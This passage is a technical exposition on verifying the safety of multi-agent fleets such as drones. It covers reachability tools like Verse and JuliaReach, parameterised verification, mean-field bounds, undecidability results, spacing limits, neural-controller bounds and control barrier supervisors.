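Agents that switch between modes create another kind of growth. If each of $N$ vehicles can cruise, brake or stop, the group has $3^N$ combinations of modes. Four vehicles have 81 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Most of these never occur. For example, a line of cars brakes roughly in order from front to back.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds only the combinations the agents reach. The user writes each agent's decision rules in Python and supplies a map, a description of the sensors, the starting states and the safety conditions that must never fail. From the starting states, the tool moves all agents forward by one short time step, checks which agents could change mode, creates a new branch for each possible change, and repeats. It tests the safety conditions at every branch.

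This requires agents to influence one another only through mode changes. A car may switch to braking because it senses the car in front, but while it stays in one mode, its motion can't depend on the other car's position. Verse therefore can't model a cruise control that continuously adjusts the car's speed to the gap ahead, or two drones joined by a cable.

In the largest scenario, with seven cars on a road with five parallel lanes, Verse explored 37 combinations of modes in 90 seconds on one core of an ordinary laptop. Schupp and colleagues had a similar gain with their flashing robots. Their first models handled at most seven robots. They increased this to 280, partly by building only the parts of the combined automaton that the robots reached and by merging equivalent steps.

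Li and colleagues also compared Verse with JuliaReach, an established tool that needs the whole combined automaton in advance. In the first test, a line of vehicles brakes one after another. A vehicle starts to brake when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres, and the safety condition requires neighbouring vehicles to stay at least 1 metre apart. In the second test, two cars change lanes.

| Scenario | Combinations Verse visits | Combinations JuliaReach needs | Time, Verse | Time, JuliaReach | Gap proved, Verse | Gap proved, JuliaReach |
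| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 vehicles braking | 4 | 9 | 1.8 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 vehicles braking | 7 | 27 | 6.2 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 vehicles braking | 11 | 81 | 21.5 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |
| 2 cars changing lanes | 5 | 11,025 | 5.6 s | 241.4 s | not reported | not reported |

Verse was 21 to 43 times faster than JuliaReach, and both tools proved every scenario safe. But the gap that Verse could prove shrank by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle, while JuliaReach's stayed near 11.9 metres. If this trend continued, Verse could prove a gap of only about 0.8 metres with five vehicles, which is too small to satisfy the 1-metre condition. Its speed advantage also shrank, from 42 times with two vehicles to 21 times with four.

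Li and colleagues give the true gap as 11.5 to 12.9 metres but don't list it separately for each number of vehicles. A valid bound can't be larger than the smallest true gap, so JuliaReach's 11.9 metres is valid only if the 11.5-metre figure comes from a different case.

Verse loses precision because it describes sets with boxes, which don't capture relations between variables, such as the fact that a car that braked late is also farther forward. Uncertainty about when one car brakes therefore adds to the uncertainty about the car behind it. JuliaReach keeps track of such relations by using zonotopes and Taylor models (polynomials with an error bound).

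Loose sets also take longer to analyse, because an oversized set can trigger mode changes that would never happen. In a scenario with three cars on an imported road map, Verse explored 7 combinations in 41 seconds using DryVR, one method of moving sets forward. Using another method, NeuReach, it explored 49 and took over half an hour, partly because NeuReach trains a neural network for every mode.

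DryVR can handle vehicles for which the user has only a simulator and no equations. It runs the simulator from sampled starting points and estimates how fast nearby runs can spread apart. The resulting set is an outer bound only if that estimate is also high enough for the runs DryVR didn't sample. An inspector who needs a strict guarantee would have to check that it is.

### Reusing one set for identical agents

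The inspector's twenty drones are of the same type, so the analyst can reuse most of the work done for one drone on the others. Suppose the example drone starts at the origin, flying east at 10 metres per second. By the earlier calculation, after 4 seconds it is between 0 and 40 metres east of the origin and at most 30 metres to either side. A second drone starts 200 metres east and 100 metres north of the first, flying north at the same speed. The analyst can turn the first drone's reachable set by 90 degrees and shift it to the new starting point. After 4 seconds, the second drone is therefore between 170 and 230 metres east and between 100 and 140 metres north of the origin.

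This works because the drone's equations of motion are the same at every location and for every compass direction. Shih and El Ghaoui require the first property for their clusters and list several common models that have it, including a ten-dimensional model of a quadcopter near hover. The pairwise method uses both properties to replace two positions and two headings with one relative position and one relative heading.

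Herbert and colleagues needed 1.6 hours of computation for each of a quadcopter's two horizontal directions, so repeating this for twenty drones would take 64 hours. If the drones are identical and the limits are the same in both directions, a single run of 1.6 hours is enough. SceneChecker builds on such symmetry transformations. Li and colleagues compare it with Verse because both tools analyse groups of agents.

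Before shifting or turning one drone's reachable set to reuse it for another, the analyst has to check that the same shift or turn leaves the disturbance limits unchanged. Wind of up to 5 metres per second from any horizontal direction meets this condition for turns about the vertical axis. If the analysis assumes wind only from the west, turning the set by 90 degrees also turns the wind and gives a wrong result, but the set can still be shifted if the wind limits are the same everywhere. The set cannot be tilted, because gravity always points down. Drones of the same type can also differ, for instance in battery age or motor strength, and the shared set must then use the highest limits found in the fleet.

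Symmetry reduces the number of sets to compute, but the analyst still has to compare the sets for each pair of drones. The twenty drones form 190 pairs, although comparing two sets usually takes far less time than computing one.

### Guarantees for any number of agents

If identical agents are interchangeable, the analysis can also ignore which agent is in which mode and record only how many are in each. Twenty vehicles with three modes each have about 3.5 billion combinations of modes but only 231 sets of counts. The saving grows with the size of the fleet, but each analysis still covers only one fleet size. Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents at once.

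Counter abstraction avoids computing the full joint state by replacing the exact number of agents in each local state with a category such as "none", "one" or "two or more". Suppose that drones share a landing pad, and that each drone is waiting, landing or landed. A drone may start landing only if no other drone is landing. The count for landing starts at "none", changes to "one" when a drone starts landing, and returns to "none" when that drone has landed. Only then may another drone start. The count never becomes "two or more", so two drones never land at the same time, however many drones the fleet has.

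Another method is to find a cutoff, a number of agents for which a successful check proves the property for all larger fleets. For the landing pad, the cutoff is two. If two drones in a fleet of a hundred could land at the same time, they could make the same moves without the other 98, because removing drones never stops one from landing. The same fault would therefore appear in a fleet of two, so checking two drones is enough to rule it out.

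This argument would fail if a drone could start landing only after three others had landed, because removing drones might then block a move. No method can find a cutoff for every system.

The landing-pad proof also assumes that drones check the pad one at a time and that every drone immediately detects when another starts to land. With a half-second radio delay, two drones could both find the pad free and start landing together. Schupp and colleagues note a similar weakness in earlier work on scalable swarm verification, which leaves out the robots' physical motion even though this may determine how the swarm behaves. They also cite work that kept the model close to each robot's actual program, but its analysis was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

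As long as the drones can't change one another's limits, a hardware bound doesn't require a cutoff argument, because each extra drone only adds one more reachable set to the product. That set may still reach the crowd, though, and a cutoff can't rule that out.

### Bounds on the fraction of agents in a region

Density methods track what fraction of the agents is in each region. Suppose that a map has 36 squares, and that each agent moves at random, with probabilities that depend on its square and its action. The next fraction in square $s'$ is then approximately

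$$\bar{\mu}_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi_t(a \mid s,\bar{\mu}_t)\,\bar{\mu}_t(s).$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_t(s)$ is the fraction of agents in square $s$ at time $t$, $\pi_t$ is the probability that an agent there chooses action $a$, and $P$ is the probability that this action takes the agent to $s'$. The computer stores 36 fractions whether there are a hundred agents or a million. This is a mean-field model, and it becomes exact as the number of agents goes to infinity.

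A limit on the fraction of agents in an unsafe region guarantees much less safety than a limit on every agent. If at most 5% of twenty drones may be over a crowd, one drone could hover there all day, or a different drone could fly over each minute until all twenty had done so. To keep every drone away, the fraction would have to stay below 5% for twenty drones and below 0.1% for a thousand.

The guarantee is weaker still if it limits only the average. Suppose each of the twenty drones independently has a 5% chance of being over the crowd at a given moment. The expected fraction over the crowd is 5%, which meets the limit exactly. But there is a 64% chance that at least one drone is over the crowd, and a 26% chance that two or more are, which would exceed the limit at that moment.

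Random variation in the fraction shrinks slowly as the fleet grows. If each agent is independently in a region with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the fraction is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p=0.3$, this is about 4.6 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.46 for 10,000.

*Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) measured how often the standard plan, which meets a limit only on average, breaks that limit. In one test, agents cross a six-by-six grid through three openings in a wall. No more than 30% of them should be in the same opening at once, and the chance of breaking this limit should be at most 40%. In 500 simulated trials for each fleet size, the standard plan broke the limit at the worst opening 38% of the time with 10 agents and 47% with 100. In another test, no more than half of a fleet of electric cars should charge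 fast at the same time, and the chance of breaking this limit should be at most 30%. The standard plan broke the limit 45 to 52% of the time.

This problem persists in larger fleets. The standard plan maximizes reward by setting the average fraction exactly at the limit. With many agents, the actual fraction is about equally likely to fall above or below that average, so the chance of exceeding the limit approaches 50%. The excess shrinks as the fleet grows, though, so the plan may be adequate for a transformer that can tolerate a brief overload.

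Fu and Dubey's method keeps the average $m$ far enough below the limit $\beta$ to allow for random variation:

$$\beta - m \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}\;\sigma.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of breaking the limit. The condition comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any probability distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. With 20 or more agents on the grid, the new plans broke the limit in at most 12% of trials and earned a reward within 5% of the standard plan's. With 50 or more cars, the plans broke the limit in at most 8% of trials, with about 42% of the cars charging fast on average. For the smallest fleet in each test, the method couldn't find a plan that met the condition, although in simulation the plans it returned broke the limit no more often than the accepted rate.

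The accepted rates in these tests are far too high for drones flying over a crowd. The margin is 1.2 standard deviations for $\delta=0.4$, but nearly 32 for $\delta=0.001$. At the larger margin, if 100 agents moved independently, the average share in an opening would have to stay below about 1% to guarantee the 30% limit. A sharper inequality would allow a higher average but would need more information about the distribution.

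The guarantee also applies to each time step separately. If a plan had a 10% chance of breaking the limit at each step, and the steps were independent, it would have an 88% chance of breaking it at least once in twenty steps. Fu and Dubey approximate the mean and standard deviation, so a rigorous guarantee also needs proven bounds on the error of both.

They assume that, once the current fractions are known, each agent makes its next random move independently of the others. They leave to future work any influence that affects all agents at once, such as a gust that pushes the whole fleet towards the crowd or a faulty software update sent to every drone. Under such an influence the errors no longer average out, so a fleet of a thousand drones could exceed the limit as easily as a fleet of twenty.

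## Where the computation or the guarantee breaks down

An attempt to bound what a fleet can do may fail to produce a useful result for three reasons. There may be no algorithm that answers the question. An algorithm may exist but need more time or memory than any computer can provide. Or the computation may finish and give a correct bound that is too large to rule anything out. Faster computers can help only with the second problem.

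### Questions that no algorithm can settle

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it for every system in a class, although individual systems may be easy to analyse.

The undecidability result for constant velocities mentioned earlier comes from Asarin, Maler and Pnueli, in *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*. They study a point that moves through a finite number of flat-sided regions and changes direction only at the boundaries. They give an algorithm that decides whether the point can get from one given area to another in two dimensions, and show that no such algorithm exists for three or more. A path in a plane can't cross itself without repeating forever, which limits the routes it can take, whereas paths in three dimensions can pass over and under one another. *On some relations between dynamical systems and transition systems*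 (1994) proves that every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be simulated by a three-dimensional system of this kind.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear systems that never switch. Even for linear systems over a finite horizon, the known proof of decidability relies on an unproved conjecture in number theory.

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) look for the boundary between decidable and undecidable cases by studying rectangular automata, in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range. In their example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They give an algorithm that decides reachability if the automaton never compares variables with different ranges of rates, and if it sets a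 variable to a new value whenever that variable's range of rates changes. Drones don't meet the second condition, because a drone's height doesn't jump when it switches from climbing to cruising.

Without that condition, one stopwatch is enough to make the problem undecidable, even if every other variable is an ordinary clock. A stopwatch is a clock that can be paused without losing its reading. An example is a drone's record of its total flying time, which stops while the drone is on the ground.

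The proof uses clocks to simulate a two-counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether it is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will halt. For each machine, Henzinger and colleagues construct an automaton that reaches a certain mode if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide halting, so it can't exist.

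A clock with a limited range can store an arbitrarily large count if its reading gets smaller as the count rises. For example, the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 can correspond to readings of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a second. Adding one to the counter then means halving the reading, which an automaton can do with a second variable that runs at either full or half speed. Suppose the automaton works in rounds of 2 seconds, and the clock reads 0.5 at the start of a round.

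1. After 1.5 seconds, the clock reads 2. The automaton sets the second variable to zero and runs it at half speed for the remaining 0.5 seconds, so it reads 0.25 at the end of the round.
2. In the next round, the second variable runs at full speed and reaches 2 after 1.75 seconds. At that moment the automaton sets the clock to zero, so the clock reads 0.25 at the end of the round.

The clock's reading has gone from 0.5 to 0.25, and the count from 1 to 2. A similar pair of rounds subtracts one from the count by doubling the reading. The clock for the other counter resets to zero whenever it reaches 2, so it returns to its old reading by the end of each round. The method works only because the second variable keeps its value when its speed changes, which the decidable class doesn't allow.

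A count of 40 corresponds to a reading of about a trillionth of a second, but reachability for rectangular automata is undecidable even without perfectly precise clocks. *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000) shows this using a definition that counts a mode as reachable only if the automaton also reaches it when the timing of events varies slightly. However, the definition allows that variation to be arbitrarily small. If the analyst fixes the precision in advance, say at one millisecond, the problem often becomes decidable. An inspector may be able to justify a fixed precision for the drones' software, since a digital controller reads its sensors and issues commands at fixed intervals.

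### Fleets of unlimited size

When the number of agents isn't fixed, checking that a property holds for every possible number is undecidable in general, even if each agent has only finitely many states (Apt and Kozen, 1986, *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*).

*Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, explains that the proofs again use counter machines. One agent runs the machine's program, and the other $n$ agents together store the counters, for instance by keeping the number of agents in a "counted" state equal to the counter's value. A counter can't exceed $n$ after $n$ steps, so $n+1$ agents are enough to simulate $n$ steps. If the machine halts after 5,000 steps, a fleet of 5,001 can reach the halting state, while much smaller fleets may show no fault. An analyst who checks fleets of two, three, four and so on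 will eventually find any fault that exists, but will search forever if there is none.

Whether an algorithm exists depends on how the agents coordinate. The table gives some of the cases Bloem and colleagues survey. A token here is a permission that only one agent can hold at a time.

| How the agents coordinate | Can an algorithm check every fleet size? |
| --- | --- |
| They pass one token round a one-way ring, and it carries no data | Yes, for many properties, by checking rings of 2 to 5 agents |
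| They pass one token round a one-way ring, and it carries data | Not in general |
| Any two agents can exchange a message | Yes |
| One agent broadcasts and all the others hear it at once | Yes for "this never happens", no for "this keeps happening" |
| An agent may act if some other agent is in a given state | Yes, by checking up to two more agents than each agent has states |
| Some rules depend on "some other agent" and others on "all other agents" | Not in general |

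The earlier landing-pad rule, which lets a drone land only if no other drone is landing, depends on all the other agents. For systems that use only rules of this type and meet some further conditions, the general cutoff is one more than twice the number of states. With three states (waiting, landing and landed), the cutoff is seven drones, although the argument specific to the landing pad needed only two.

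Bloem and colleagues also cover networks in which agents receive messages only from others within radio range. If messages always arrive and the network can form chains of any length, no algorithm can decide in general whether some agent can reach a given state. The question becomes decidable under the more realistic assumption that any message may get lost, because lost messages disrupt the exact counting needed to simulate a counter machine.

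Neural networks that process a whole fleet have similar limits. A message-passing neural network takes a graph as input, such as drones connected by radio links. In each layer, every node adds up its neighbours' values and combines the total with its own. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves a limit for networks that give one answer for the whole graph. If graphs can be any size, with enough connections and sufficiently detailed node labels, no algorithm can decide whether some graph produces a specified output. An inspector therefore couldn't count on an algorithm to determine whether such a network would ever approve a dangerous formation when the fleet can be any size.

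Sälzer and Lange prove that the check is possible for networks that give an answer about a single node, if each node has a limited number of neighbours. Information travels only one link per layer, so with three layers and at most four neighbours per drone, the answer for one drone depends on at most 53 drones, including itself, however large the fleet is. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to the inspector's fleet, because it has exactly twenty drones.

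### When the computation costs too much

A finite horizon and fixed precision make many undecidable questions finite, but answering them can still take an enormous amount of computation. A controller that chooses among three modes ten times a second has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible sequences of choices in ten seconds. If the model allows infinitely many switches in a finite time, a finite horizon doesn't guarantee a finite problem. Asarin and Maler, in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, connect such infinite switching with the ability of constant-velocity systems to encode problems harder than the halting problem.

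The computation that Hamilton-Jacobi methods require depends on the size of the grid. With six state variables per drone and 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10^12 points for one drone and 10^24 for two drones modeled jointly.

| Drones | State variables | Grid points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | $10^{12}$ |
| 2 | 12 | $10^{24}$ |
| 8 | 48 | $10^{96}$ |

At eight bytes per point, the grid for two drones takes 8 trillion terabytes. The grid for eight drones has more points than the observable universe has atoms (roughly $10^{80}$). A coarser grid doesn't help enough. With only ten points per variable, eight drones still need $10^{48}$ points, and on a map one kilometre wide, neighbouring points would be over 100 metres apart.

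This growth comes from the grid, and methods that exploit the system's structure can often avoid it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation has handled linear systems with more than a billion state variables, linear systems with mode switches and hundreds of variables, and nonlinear systems with tens. Standard linear methods can handle only about 1,000 variables. Eight drones with 48 variables are therefore easy to analyse if a linear model is good enough, but could be very difficult if the drones dive and turn hard.

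Some problems are hard whatever method the analyst uses. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time, and most computer scientists believe no fast ones exist.

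In 1984, Hopcroft, Schwartz and Sharir proved that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether labelled rectangles can move from one arrangement to another inside a larger rectangle without overlapping. Demaine, Fekete and colleagues (2019) credit this work and a paper by Hopcroft and Wilfong with showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it also lies within PSPACE. Solovey and Halperin proved in *On the hardness of unlabeled multi-robot motion planning* that the problem is still PSPACE-hard for identical square robots among obstacles when it doesn't matter which robot ends up where.

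The difficulty comes from the number of moving parts. For disc-shaped robots among obstacles with $n$ corners, Yap found algorithms whose running time grows as $n^2$ for two robots and $n^3$ for three. The parts needn't be separate robots. *Lower bounds for motion planning* describes a proof in which the movements of connected robot parts through a system of tunnels simulate a type of Turing machine.

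Reachability can take even more computation to decide for Petri nets, which model a fleet by counting how many agents are in each state. Each event lowers some counts and raises others by fixed amounts. For example, an event might move two drones out of "waiting", one to "landing" and the other to "holding". Bloem and colleagues explain that systems in which agents exchange messages in pairs can be written as Petri nets. The reachability problem is to decide whether the net can get from one exact set of counts to another. Mayr gave an algorithm in 1981, so the problem is decidable. Forty years later, work by Leroux and by Czerwiński and Orlikowski established that it is Ackermann-complete.

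The worst-case running time therefore grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials. In one common version, the function's values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and its value at 4 has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

The result applies to exact targets, such as three drones landing and none waiting, with no limit on the size of the fleet. An inspector would more often ask whether two or more drones can land at once. Esparza's *Keeping a Crowd Safe* surveys the complexity of such safety questions for any number of identical programs. For Petri nets, answering an "at least two" question takes at most exponential memory, which is still a lot but far less than the exact question can require. With twenty drones and three modes, there are only 231 possible sets of counts, so a computer can check them all.

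### How far approximation helps

The undecidability and PSPACE-hardness results concern exact yes-or-no answers, which an outer bound doesn't have to give. The simplest bound, top speed multiplied by time, holds for every program a drone could run, including one that simulates a counter machine.

The rectangle problem is hard because the rectangles can block one another. The product of the drones' individual reachable sets ignores blocking, so it takes only one calculation per drone, but it includes some impossible states. For example, if two drones enter a tunnel too narrow for them to pass each other, the product includes states in which they have swapped places. These extra states are harmless if the inspector only wants to keep both drones away from a crowd outside the tunnel.

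Approximation can't remove the limits altogether. For an undecidable class, any method that always finishes and never calls an unsafe system safe must leave some safe systems unproved, because otherwise it would decide the exact question. The same argument applies to fast methods for PSPACE-hard problems, assuming those problems have no fast exact algorithms. More computing time or a better method may prove a particular system safe, but other safe systems will always remain unproved.

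### When the bound excludes too little

Even an exact reachable set can be too large to use. Suppose the example drones hover at one height above a square kilometre, and the inspector wants to rule out collisions whatever their software does. The circles that the drones can reach then mustn't overlap. If these circles lie within the square kilometre, their total area can't exceed a million square metres, so the number of drones is at most

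$$N(t) \le \frac{10^6}{\pi\, r(t)^2},$$

where $r(t)$ is the radius in metres after $t$ seconds. The right-hand column allows for wind of up to 5 metres per second that may blow differently on each drone.

| Horizon | Radius in still air | Most drones, still air | Most drones, with wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 50,929 | 5,658 |
| 2 s | 10 m | 3,183 | 795 |
| 4 s | 30 m | 353 | 127 |
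| 10 s | 90 m | 39 | 16 |
| 30 s | 290 m | 3 | 1 |
| 60 s | 590 m | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are slightly too high because circles always leave gaps between them. The densest arrangement covers about 91% of a large area, which lowers the still-air limits to about 320 drones per square kilometre at 4 seconds and 35 at 10 seconds.

For the first two seconds, the radius of each drone's reachable set grows with the square of time, so doubling the horizon cuts the number of drones that fit by a factor of 16. The decline slows once the drones can reach top speed, but after a minute the circle for a single drone is larger than the square kilometre.

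The same calculation can convert the spacing between drones into a time during which they cannot collide. If 100 drones hover in an even square grid over the square kilometre, they are 100 metres apart, and the bound rules out collisions for 6 seconds. With 10,000 drones, the spacing is 10 metres and the guarantee lasts 1.4 seconds. Flying at different heights adds only limited protection, because software that can steer a drone anywhere can also make it climb or dive.

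People on the ground reduce the usable area in the same way. With a ten-second horizon, even a small group of spectators rules out every launch site within 90 metres, an area of about 25,000 square metres. Twenty such groups whose circles don't overlap rule out half of the square kilometre.

A better algorithm can't shrink these circles, because in this model a drone can reach every point in its circle. Two drones whose circles overlap could therefore collide if their software steered them towards each other. In other analyses, approximation errors, including the wrapping effect, can make a computed set too large, and more computing can often reduce that excess. Such excess may be the only reason that the analysis failed in the insulin example from earlier.

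The inspector can get a smaller bound only by changing the hardware or relying on an assumption about how the drones fly. For example, capping the top speed at 5 metres per second in the motor hardware would reduce the radius at 10 seconds from 90 to 47.5 metres and raise the limit from 39 drones to 141.

### Recomputing the bound during flight

Drones may not need a ten-second bound if they measure their positions every second and compute new reachable sets each time. These one-second sets stay small even when the drones are moving. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second will be between 7.5 and 10 metres ahead after one second, and at most 2.5 metres to either side.

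Measurement errors matter more over such short horizons. If each drone's position is known only to within 2 metres, the one-second radius for a hovering drone grows from 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and the maximum number of drones that fit in a square kilometre falls from about 51,000 to 15,700. The drones also need fresh information about their neighbours, so communication is the practical bottleneck.

A more serious problem is that a series of short guarantees doesn't add up to a long one. Suppose two drones are 25 metres apart and flying straight at each other, each at 10 metres per second. They can close the gap by at most 20 metres in the next second, so a one-second check correctly rules out a collision in that time. A second later they are 5 metres apart and will collide in a quarter of a second. Swerving as hard as possible in that time would move each drone only about 16 centimetres sideways.

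Each check must therefore also establish that a safe fallback will still exist at the next check, so the state must stay outside $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$. Outside that set, the value function also gives the commands to use, as Bansal and colleagues point out. The fallback must end in a state that the system can safely maintain, or the protection would stop at the horizon.

Braking to a hover is the simplest fallback for the example drones. The time between checks, $\Delta$, adds to the stopping distance in the same way as a reaction delay. For two drones flying straight at each other, the gap at each check must therefore be at least

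$$d_{\min} = 2\left(V\Delta + \frac{V^2}{2A}\right).$$

This gives 40 metres with one check per second and 22 metres with ten. The drones that were 25 metres apart could still have stopped if both had braked immediately, but they couldn't safely have waited another second.

The drones must stay at least 20 metres apart at this speed to have room to stop, however often they check. If each drone reserves a circle big enough to keep flying until the next check and then stop, at most 795 drones fit in a square kilometre with one check per second, and 2,630 with ten. Checking continuously would raise the limit to only 3,183. To fit more than that, the operator would have to slow the drones down or give them stronger brakes.

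When each drone brakes inside its own reserved circle, none relies on another's manoeuvre, so there is no need to compute $\mathcal{B}_{\text{must}}$ for the whole fleet. Swerving could allow closer spacing, but one drone's swerve may take it into another's path, and the pairwise method described earlier gives a guarantee for only three vehicles. Because hovering drains the battery, each drone also needs enough charge to land and a clear place to do so.

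Frequently recomputing the bound can replace a long horizon only if each drone has a trusted supervisor, as in an enforced envelope, that can apply the brakes in time. Without one, if an intruder has replaced the drone's software, a new calculation may show that a collision has become possible, but the software may not brake in response.

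## Narrowing the envelope with verified controllers and supervisors

With a ten-second horizon and no assumptions about software, at most 39 of the example drones fit over a square kilometre. An operator who wants to fly more of them, or fly them closer to people, needs a smaller envelope. The inspector must trust one verified controller to accept a closed-loop envelope, or a supervisor to accept an enforced envelope.

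### Bounding a neural network controller

Many newer controllers are neural networks. An analyst can bound a network's output by computing each layer's range of possible values from the previous layer's range.

Suppose a drone should hover at a certain point. Let $p$ be its distance past that point in metres and $v$ its speed away from it in metres per second, both along one line. A network with two neurons sets the acceleration $u$:

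$$h_1 = \max(0,\ p+v), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ p+v-1), \qquad u = -2h_1 + h_2.$$

If $p$ and $v$ both start between 0 and 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The sum $p+v$ is between 0 and 2, so the first neuron receives a value between 0 and 2 and the second a value between −1 and 1.
2. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.
3. The output is lowest if $h_1=2$ and $h_2=0$, and highest if $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$, so $u$ is between −4 and 1.

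Neither extreme can happen, because both neurons receive the same sum. When $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ must be 1. The true range of $u$ is −3 to 0, so the bound is valid but includes commands to push away from the hover point, which the network never outputs.

The analyst then puts this range into the motion model. If the drone holds each command for 0.1 seconds, its speed changes by a tenth of $u$, and the new speed is between −0.4 and 1.1 metres per second. A drone that could use its full 5 metres per second squared in either direction would end up between −0.5 and 1.5. The exact range under this network is −0.2 to 0.8, so the calculated upper bound has risen from 1 to 1.1 even though the network slows the fastest drone. The new ranges of position and speed go back into the network for the next step, and the two calculations alternate until the horizon. The excess builds up over these steps, much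 like the wrapping effect.

In a group, one agent's command may also depend on its neighbours' states, so uncertainty spreads from agent to agent. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) describe *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* as, to their knowledge, the first work to address this problem explicitly. For agents with linear dynamics, their algorithm computes each agent's next box of possible states from its own current box and its neighbours' current boxes, so no calculation involves the whole group.

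Instead of passing ranges from layer to layer, they consider all the neurons at once. A neuron with input $a$ and output $y$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge a$ and $y(y-a)=0$, and conditions of this kind fit into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. For each side of the box, the program finds the smallest limit $h$ for which

$$\Delta + \Theta + \Psi(h) \preceq 0.$$

The symbol $\preceq 0$ means that $z^\top(\Delta+\Theta+\Psi(h))z$ is at most zero for every vector $z$. Let $z$ list all the values in the network, followed by a 1. The matrix $\Delta$ describes the current boxes, and $z^\top\Delta z$ is at least zero whenever the agents are inside them. The matrix $\Theta$ does the same for the neurons. Since these two terms are at least zero and all three add up to at most zero, $z^\top\Psi(h)z$ can't be positive, which means the agent's next state stays within $h$.

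Gates and colleagues tested the method on a line of nine vehicles travelling at about 20 metres per second. Each vehicle follows the one ahead using a neural network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The reachable sets cover five steps of 0.1 seconds after the target speed drops by 2 metres per second. In a second test, the controllers of a four-area power network react to a sudden change in load, and the sets cover three one-second steps. For lines of up to five vehicles, Gates and colleagues also compared the method's run time with that of an existing method that treats the line as one large system.

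| Vehicles | One calculation per vehicle | One joint calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s |

With five vehicles, the joint calculation takes over 11 hours. Gates and colleagues report that both methods give the same bounds.

The horizon is only half a second, though, and the vehicles' commands stay within 5 metres per second squared, so hardware limits alone keep each vehicle within about 0.6 metres of where its starting speed would take it. The model has no unknown disturbances such as wind, and the sets hold only at the end of each step. A variant of the vehicle test also allowed for a 1% error in the vehicle model, which made the sets larger.

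### Braking in time

A supervisor doesn't need to know what the network will do, but it does need to know when to step in. Suppose two drones are a distance $d$ apart, the gap is closing at speed $c$, and they can brake at up to $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If both brake fully, the closing speed falls at a rate of $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$, and the gap shrinks by $c^2/2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$ before it stops closing. To stay at least $D$ apart, they therefore need

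$$d - \frac{c^2}{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)} \ge D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \le \sqrt{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(d-D)}.$$

This is the condition for the car and the wall again, except that both sides can now brake. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, turn it into a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary:

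$$h = \sqrt{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)(d-D)} - c, \qquad \dot h \ge -\gamma h^3.$$

The second condition limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as $h$ approaches zero. Even if $h$ falls as fast as the condition allows, it never reaches zero, because after $t$ seconds it equals $h_0/\sqrt{1+2\gamma h_0^2 t}$.

For two example drones 25 metres apart, with $D$ set to 5 metres, the highest safe closing speed is 20 metres per second. With $\gamma = 0.01$, drones closing at 10 metres per second may still speed up towards each other. At 18 metres per second, they must brake at a combined 8.9 metres per second squared, and at 20 they need the full 10 metres per second squared.

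The supervisor chooses the safe commands $u_i$ closest to the commands $\hat u_i$ that the drones' own software issues:

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_i \lVert u_i - \hat u_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition for every pair and } \lVert u_i\rVert \le \alpha_i.$$

The barrier conditions are linear in the commands, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. For twenty drones flying at the same height, the program has 40 unknowns and at most 190 pair conditions. Wang and colleagues prove that each robot can ignore others beyond a certain distance.

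They also split the work so that each robot can run its own filter, with more agile robots doing more of the avoiding. In one experiment, three small robots that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and a large one limited to 0.5 drove to the opposite corners of a rectangle. Each small robot took 80% of the responsibility for avoiding the large one, and turned aside while it kept going. A robot that doesn't know its neighbours' limits can start from a low estimate and raise it when it sees them accelerate harder. A supervisor that counts on other machines to brake has to assume the lowest acceleration they might have, whereas an analyst working out a hardware envelope has to assume the highest.

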